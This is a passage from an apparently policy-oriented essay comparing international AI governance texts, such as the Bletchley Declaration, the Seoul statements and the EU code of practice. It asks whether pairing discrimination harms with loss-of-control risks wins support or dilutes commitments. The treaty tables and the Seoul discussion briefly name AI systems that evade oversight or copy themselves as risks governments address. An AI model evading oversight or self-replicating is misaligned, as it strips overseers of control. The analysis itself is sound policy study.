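| G7 code, 2023 | Developers "devote attention" to bias | Developers "devote attention" to weapons and self-replication | Voluntary questionnaire that names bias but not weapons | 7 governments and the EU |
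| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | Not named | Not named, but support for safety institutes | Ambition to build a network for safety science | 10 countries and the EU |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Parties must have measures against discrimination | Not in the articles | Reports to a conference of the parties, once in force | 20 states and the EU signed; one state and the EU ratified |
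| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Not named | Weapons and systems that evade oversight | Plan for risk thresholds, absent from the Paris statement | 27 countries and the EU |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Bias "needs to be addressed" | Governments "resolve" to cooperate on frontier risks | Research network for frontier safety | 28 countries and the EU |
| OECD principles, revised 2024 | AI actors "should" respect non-discrimination | People should be able to stop misbehaving systems | Surveys and a database of national policies | 47 adherents, including the EU |
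| Paris statement, 2025 | Human rights in general | Not named | None for either harm | 58 countries and two organisations on the first-day list |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Not named | Not named | Voluntary initiatives that need not cover either harm | 89 countries and two organisations |
| UN resolution 78/265, 2024 | Assembly "encourages" checks for bias and "calls upon" states to stop using some systems | Not named | None for either harm | 193 members, without a vote |
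| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Not named | No model above a company's own risk thresholds | Each company publishes a safety framework | 16 companies, later 20 |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Companies consider whether discrimination is a systemic risk | Companies must always assess loss of control | Reports to the AI Office, with fines under the AI Act | Companies that choose to sign |

The coalition hypothesis is that a document covering both harms attracts more parties, or firmer promises from the same parties, than a document covering one. The dilution hypothesis is that a harm gets weaker wording or less follow-up when the document also covers the other. Both could be true, since a document could attract more signatories but contain weaker commitments. Political scientists developed the reasoning behind each hypothesis long before AI negotiations began.

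### Why linking issues might help

Issue linkage means negotiating two issues as one package. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) observed that most well-known linkage proposals were attempts by a country with power on one issue to use it to get its way on another. They added a second motive, mutual gain, drawn from the economics of exchange. If two governments care most about different issues, each can give way on the one it cares about less, and both gain.

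Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, describes how President Nixon got Japan to limit its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which the United States still occupied. Nixon had similar leverage over Taiwan and South Korea but refused to link textiles to security there. Musgrave concludes that a leader's power may lie more in resisting a link than in forcing one. A summit host has some of this power because it can keep a subject out of the first draft.

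Governments also link issues when they come to see them as connected. Haas argued in *Why Collaborate?* (1980) that changes in knowledge and goals lead negotiators to redefine what counts as one issue. Scholars in this tradition distinguish tactical linkage, which mainly holds a coalition together, from substantive linkage, which rests on a real connection between the issues.

Haas thought the UN negotiations on the law of the sea had packaged their issues together too early. He called ocean resources a "very heterogeneous group of concerns" with only their location in common. The blog post *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011) quotes this passage and firmly rejects it. A sceptic could make the same complaint about AI, since a benefits model that flags too many women and an agent that copies itself are both software but need different experts and remedies.

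Some connections between the two harms are substantive. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse, even if nobody builds a system that escapes control. The paper presents this hypothesis about mechanisms as a first step. The UN scientific panel's finding about languages with little training data supports a firmer connection, because weak safeguards in those languages are a problem for both fairness and weapons control. Few of the texts in the table make such a connection. Most put the two harms side by side, which looks more like tactical linkage.

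There is some evidence that linkage works. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, studied European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945 and found that adding the offer of a trade deal substantially raised the chance of agreement. The study included negotiations that failed, without which it couldn't have shown what made signing more likely. The AI documents don't allow this comparison, because every text in the table reached agreement and there is no comparable record of drafts that failed.

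A government gains very little from a sentence "welcoming" work on bias, compared with the measurable benefit an ally gets from lower tariffs in a trade deal. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, found that linking issues in farm trade negotiations helps governments overcome opposition at home, and that institutions strengthen this effect by making the link credible. The AI summits had no such institution. When bias dropped out in Seoul, no rule allowed a government that cared about it to hold back its cooperation on frontier AI.

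Linking issues can also make agreement harder. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, showed that adding an issue or a party can shrink or eliminate the zone of possible agreement, which is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. He also showed that adding an issue can create or enlarge that zone.

### A worked example with three governments

Suppose governments X and Y are negotiating by consensus, so either can block a text that leaves it worse off. X cares most about discrimination and Y about loss of control. A fairness clause is worth +3 to X and −1 to Y, which would have to change how its agencies work. A clause on loss of control is worth +3 to Y and −1 to X, whose AI companies would bear the costs.

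Each clause fails by itself, because Y blocks the fairness clause and X blocks the control clause. Together they give each government +2, so the package passes. In Musgrave's model, too, the parties deadlock on each issue alone but agree when the two are combined.

Now a third government, Z, joins the talks. It uses AI heavily in policing and welfare, so it would lose 3 from the fairness clause. It would gain 1 from a control clause because it worries about other countries' frontier models.

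| Text | X | Y | Z | Result under consensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness clause only | +3 | −1 | −3 | Fails |
| Control clause only | −1 | +3 | +1 | Fails |
| Both clauses | +2 | +2 | −2 | Fails |
| Neither clause | 0 | 0 | 0 | Passes |

Of the four texts, only the one that makes no commitment on either harm passes. Once Z joins, the package fails, even though it would still leave the three governments better off in total (+2). In a majority vote, X and Y would outvote Z two to one. A sponsor in the General Assembly could call that vote, but a summit host couldn't.

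The drafters can't make this package benefit both X and Z by weakening the fairness clause, because whatever one gains from either clause, the other loses. At half strength, the fairness clause costs Z 1.5, and the package still leaves Z at −0.5. With the clause at a third of its strength, the package leaves both X and Z at zero, so neither has a positive reason to sign. Weakening the clause further makes X worse off than with no deal.

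Adding a third issue can make the package benefit every government. If X and Y pay for a training programme that costs them 1 each and is worth 3 to Z, the full package gives each government a net gain of 1. Resolution 78/265 resembles this bargain, but it didn't guarantee funding for the technology and training it promised developing countries.

The numbers exclude mere mentions, which don't oblige governments to do anything. A text can therefore name both harms without committing to address either. The text endorsed in New Delhi doesn't even name both, perhaps because some governments object to including a word that later negotiators could reuse.

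### Breadth against depth

A commitment's depth is hard to judge from its wording alone. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measured a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this standard, even a legal duty can be shallow. For example, the Council of Europe's duty on discrimination requires little change from a government that already has good equality laws.

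Downs and his co-authors were responding to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaty promises with little enforcement. They compared this to praising a school orchestra for making few mistakes without asking how hard the music was. States likewise choose commitments they can manage. The New Delhi declaration is an extreme case, since a government could hardly violate it.

A model of tariffs shows why harder promises need stronger enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each is tempted to break an agreement to cut them. If the agreement cuts tariffs by 5%, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to deter cheating. Deeper cuts require the threat of longer retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

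Retaliation is poorly suited to enforcing commitments on discrimination. A tariff hurts the trading partner, which then has a reason to respond, but the Swedish benefits model hurt people in Sweden and did other governments no harm. The effects of losing control of an AI system could cross borders, so other governments have more at stake. But they would have to detect a violation before it caused an accident, and few can inspect an unreleased model.

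The usual argument about breadth is that reluctant members weaken an agreement. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates it with eleven states ranked by how much pollution each would like to allow, from least to most. If all eleven vote on one limit, the majority settles on the sixth state's preferred limit. If only the five greenest states join, they settle on the third state's, which is much stricter.

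Gilligan replies that this result depends on every state having the same limit. If a treaty can set different limits for different states, it can admit a reluctant state without relaxing the limits on the others. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals worked this way. When it came into force in 1989, it set different permitted levels for its members, 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of the consumption of the main chemicals.

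The same idea could make the three-government package acceptable to Z. Suppose the fairness clause lowers Z's payoff by 3 only because Z would have to change its own police and welfare systems, and X and Y gain nothing from those changes. Exempting Z then leaves X and Y with +2 each and Z with +1. The convention does something similar by letting each party choose how to cover private companies. But in Gilligan's model, states bargain over each other's obligations, while under the convention each party chooses its own and doesn't have to give anything in return for a lighter one.

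The trade-off between winning support and keeping commitments strong is more likely to arise in summit declarations, because every government endorses the same words. The phrase "as appropriate" allows governments to make different levels of effort, including none.

In later research, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argue in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that depth has several dimensions, including how specific an agreement is. The AI texts support this distinction. The Seoul ministers described runaway systems precisely but required little, whereas the convention's duties are binding but quite general. In trade, Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, expect a trade-off between breadth and depth in a large group's first agreement but not in its follow-up agreements. At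 the AI summits, by contrast, the first declaration had the most on both harms taken together, and the later ones had less.

### How well the two hypotheses fit

The hypothesis that covering both harms brings in more governments fits the table poorly. The three government texts that cover both harms at least partly have 8, 29 and 47 parties. The three that name only one have 21, 28 and 193, and the three that name neither have 11, 60 and 91.

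The Bletchley Declaration is the strongest example of combining the harms to win support, but there is no public evidence that any government would have declined to join without the wording on fairness. The UK's objectives for the summit left out discrimination, while the declaration included fairness and bias, and governments as different as China and the United States agreed to it. This is consistent with the wording having helped win support, but about as many governments accepted the Seoul ministerial statement, which didn't mention fairness.

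Most governments may want a different trade from one that exchanges commitments on fairness for commitments on catastrophic risk. The UN received over 1,500 written submissions before its Global Dialogue, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Trading fairness for catastrophic risk commitments might therefore unite campaigners and researchers without bringing in many governments. In 2024, 193 UN members supported a link between rights and development.

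The evidence better fits the dilution hypothesis, that combining the harms weakens commitments. The firmest commitments each focus on one kind of harm. The convention's duties concern discrimination, the Seoul companies' promise to withhold models concerns severe risks, and the EU code's compulsory assessments cover loss of control but not discrimination. After Bletchley's wording on bias disappeared, the Seoul ministers also replaced "issues of control" with a much clearer description of a system that evades oversight.

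However, the EU code covers both harms without weakening its treatment of loss of control, although it moved discrimination down the list. The G7's follow-up questionnaire instead favors fairness, since it names bias and leaves out weapons. Covering both harms in one text seems to put one of them at risk of neglect, and which one depends on who designs the follow-up.

Treating the harms separately and making firm commitments could appear together even if neither caused the other. People who want firm rules may choose a narrow subject and a willing group, while a sponsor who wants the support of all 193 UN members avoids anything difficult.

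Two cases fit neither hypothesis. The Seoul leaders' declaration had only 11 parties, most of them Western democracies, yet it named neither harm, so its vagueness can't be explained by a clash of interests or by a text that covered too much. In 2024 the OECD moved non-discrimination to the top of its list of values and added a clause on stopping AI systems. These changes made the text somewhat stronger on both subjects without attracting many new adherents or losing existing ones, perhaps because adherents knew the principles would still not bind them.

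### Size, hosts, Washington and the law

The texts differ in more than whether they combine the two kinds of harm, but some pairs are roughly alike in a few of the other respects.

| Pair | Roughly the same | Different | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley and the Seoul ministers | Number of parties, US president, UK as an organiser | South Korea as co-host, separate headings for safety and inclusivity | Bias disappears and severe risks become clearer |
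| UN resolution 78/265 and the Seoul ministers | US president, year, no legal force | 193 parties against 28, development against safety | The larger group names discrimination and the smaller one names severe risks |
| Paris and New Delhi | US president, no legal force | Host, US support, number of parties | Human rights and "safe" disappear |
| Convention and EU code | Europe, some legal weight | Human rights body against product regulation | Each has firm duties on a different harm |

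A larger group doesn't always agree to less. The whole General Assembly accepted more on discrimination than the 28 parties to the Seoul ministerial statement did. Size may affect the strength of commitments more than the subjects they cover, since the Assembly could agree to "encourage" checks for bias partly because encouragement commits states to so little.

Bias appeared in the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul one. The Seoul declaration was divided into headings that left bias without a clear place, which is a more specific explanation than a change of host. Hosts matter, but the UK helped to organise both summits.

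US policy can't explain Seoul either, because the same administration had just led a UN resolution with detailed wording on discrimination. It better explains New Delhi, where the text avoided most of what Washington had reportedly disliked in Paris. The US position on frontier risks in 2026 was mixed. Tanner and colleagues describe a June executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release, but ruled out mandatory licensing. At the UN Dialogue a month later, the US speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth.

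The G7 summit in Évian that June shows how hard it is to separate these causes. The leaders adopted nine declarations, but Tanner and colleagues found that none of the leaders' texts mentioned the Hiroshima process, whose questionnaire the OECD had updated only weeks before. France hosted the summit, as it had in Paris, and the Trump administration took part. Either fact could explain the omission, as could a lack of interest.

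Europe's legally binding rules treat fairness harms and catastrophic risk separately, perhaps because a binding duty needs a definite subject and someone to enforce it. A commitment can be firmly worded without being legally binding, as the Seoul companies' voluntary promise was. Binding duties can also be delayed. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Those obligations cover hiring and public benefits, where much of the discrimination occurs. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models still began in August. Legislators could delay only the first set of rules because the Act deals with the two subjects in different parts.

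No comparison among the nine government texts can isolate the effect of combining the harms, because at least four other factors could also explain differences in their commitments. Comparing Bletchley with Seoul comes closest, but the Seoul negotiators had six more months of research to draw on.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

The dispute over combining the harms is partly about attention. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk.

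The distraction argument depends on several steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one version, in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, and this draws effort away from present harms. The first step may have the cause backwards, since ChatGPT could have increased investment, and faster development could then have made people worry about existential risk. More investment also doesn't necessarily draw effort away from present harms, because it can bring more scrutiny.

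According to the same analysis, a more serious version of the argument is that technology executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could well distract from present harms. Someone would still have to show that talk of existential risk gave the executives their influence.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how different portrayals of AI risk affected people's concerns, using three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and the UK. Narratives about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about current harms. Participants consistently prioritized present threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

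This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes it as support for a general rule that people who worry about one AI problem tend to worry about others too. The experiments support only the narrower claim that reading a warning didn't reduce people's other concerns. Respondents could express concern about every problem without having to choose which one a government should fund.

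Message testing suggests that present harms are also better at getting people's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting public movement, while concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. None of these present harms is discrimination, so a campaign on AI and jobs could win wide public support without helping a woman wrongly flagged by a benefits model.

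Neither study measured what happens inside institutions. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

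Negotiators' time is much more fixed than public concern. Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN Dialogue in July 2026. If each had spoken for only three minutes, their statements would have taken more than eight hours of a two-day meeting, not counting replies or statements by organisations. Drafting time is limited too. If each disputed paragraph takes five hours to settle and negotiators have 20 hours, they can settle four and must postpone a fifth or word it more vaguely.

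A person can therefore worry about both discrimination and loss of control, but the time a committee spends on one is not available for the other. Staff and access to models are limited in the same way. When the UK's institute stopped working on bias, public concern about bias could not replace the institute's ability to test unreleased models.

But separate meetings take up time too, especially for governments with few AI experts. The Dialogue overlapped with another UN forum on the information society in Geneva, and the AI for Good summit began there on the Dialogue's second day. China's AI conference followed in Shanghai ten days later. Large ministries could send a team to each, but small ones had to choose. A single text covering both harms may be the only one they can help write.

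### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

People who disagree about which harm matters more might still want the same rule. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term borrowed from constitutional law. The parties settle on a practical measure without resolving their deeper disagreement. This makes sense when the disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about this way.

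Stix and Maas argue that a divided field loses influence because policymakers start to treat its members as rival interest groups. They cite nanotechnology as a warning, since a public quarrel between experts in 2003 reduced the subject to a caricature. They take as their model the natural and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems during the Cold War. These scientists agreed closely on concrete goals, built links with Soviet scientists and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. This is a better example of unity than of bundling, because the scientists were united on a single narrow aim.

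The paper suggests four areas where the two AI camps could cooperate: caution in publishing research that others could misuse, rules for military AI, protection against disinformation, and protection against systems that manipulate people. The record since then is mixed. Disinformation was the only specific AI risk in the Paris statement's paragraph on safety, and harmful manipulation is on the EU code's compulsory list. Governments are still deciding whether to negotiate on military AI.

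The clearest agreement has been on child protection, which is not one of the four subjects. In Évian, G7 leaders called for age-appropriate AI systems and coordinated measures against AI-generated sexual images of children. The UN Dialogue's co-chairs singled out child protection a few weeks later. Governments can support such rules out of concern for rights, safety or family values without agreeing on which reason is right.

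Stix and Maas acknowledged weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement without shared reasons may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It can also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst of all, the parties may agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI", and so get no practical measure and lose the chance to discuss their differences openly. While working on the paper, Stix was coordinating the EU expert group that had dropped its red lines and kept "trustworthy AI".

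The best argument for combining the harms is that some measures protect against both. An outside audit before release can test for bias and for self-replication, and a shared incident-reporting system can collect both kinds of failure. Tanner and colleagues report that officials and experts who met in July 2026 to discuss that summer's summits broadly agreed on the need for independent evaluators beyond the government safety institutes. But a shared procedure does not ensure equal treatment. Someone still has to decide which tests an audit includes and what result counts as a failure, and the G7 questionnaire and the EU code show how easily one harm can be left out at that stage. A text would have to name the tests for each harm to prevent this.

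The best argument for separation is that a government hostile to fairness rules shouldn't be able to block protection against a catastrophe that could affect everyone. In the worked example, Z blocks the package even though it would welcome the control clause. But separating the clauses doesn't solve the problem, because X then blocks the control clause to protect its companies. Y and Z could sign it without X, for gains of +3 and +1, but their agreement would not bind the companies in X.

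Separation therefore works best when the governments that matter most for a harm are willing to sign. For frontier AI, that means the United States and China above all. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much that autumn unless those two governments first cooperated on specific problems. One example they gave was responding to incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
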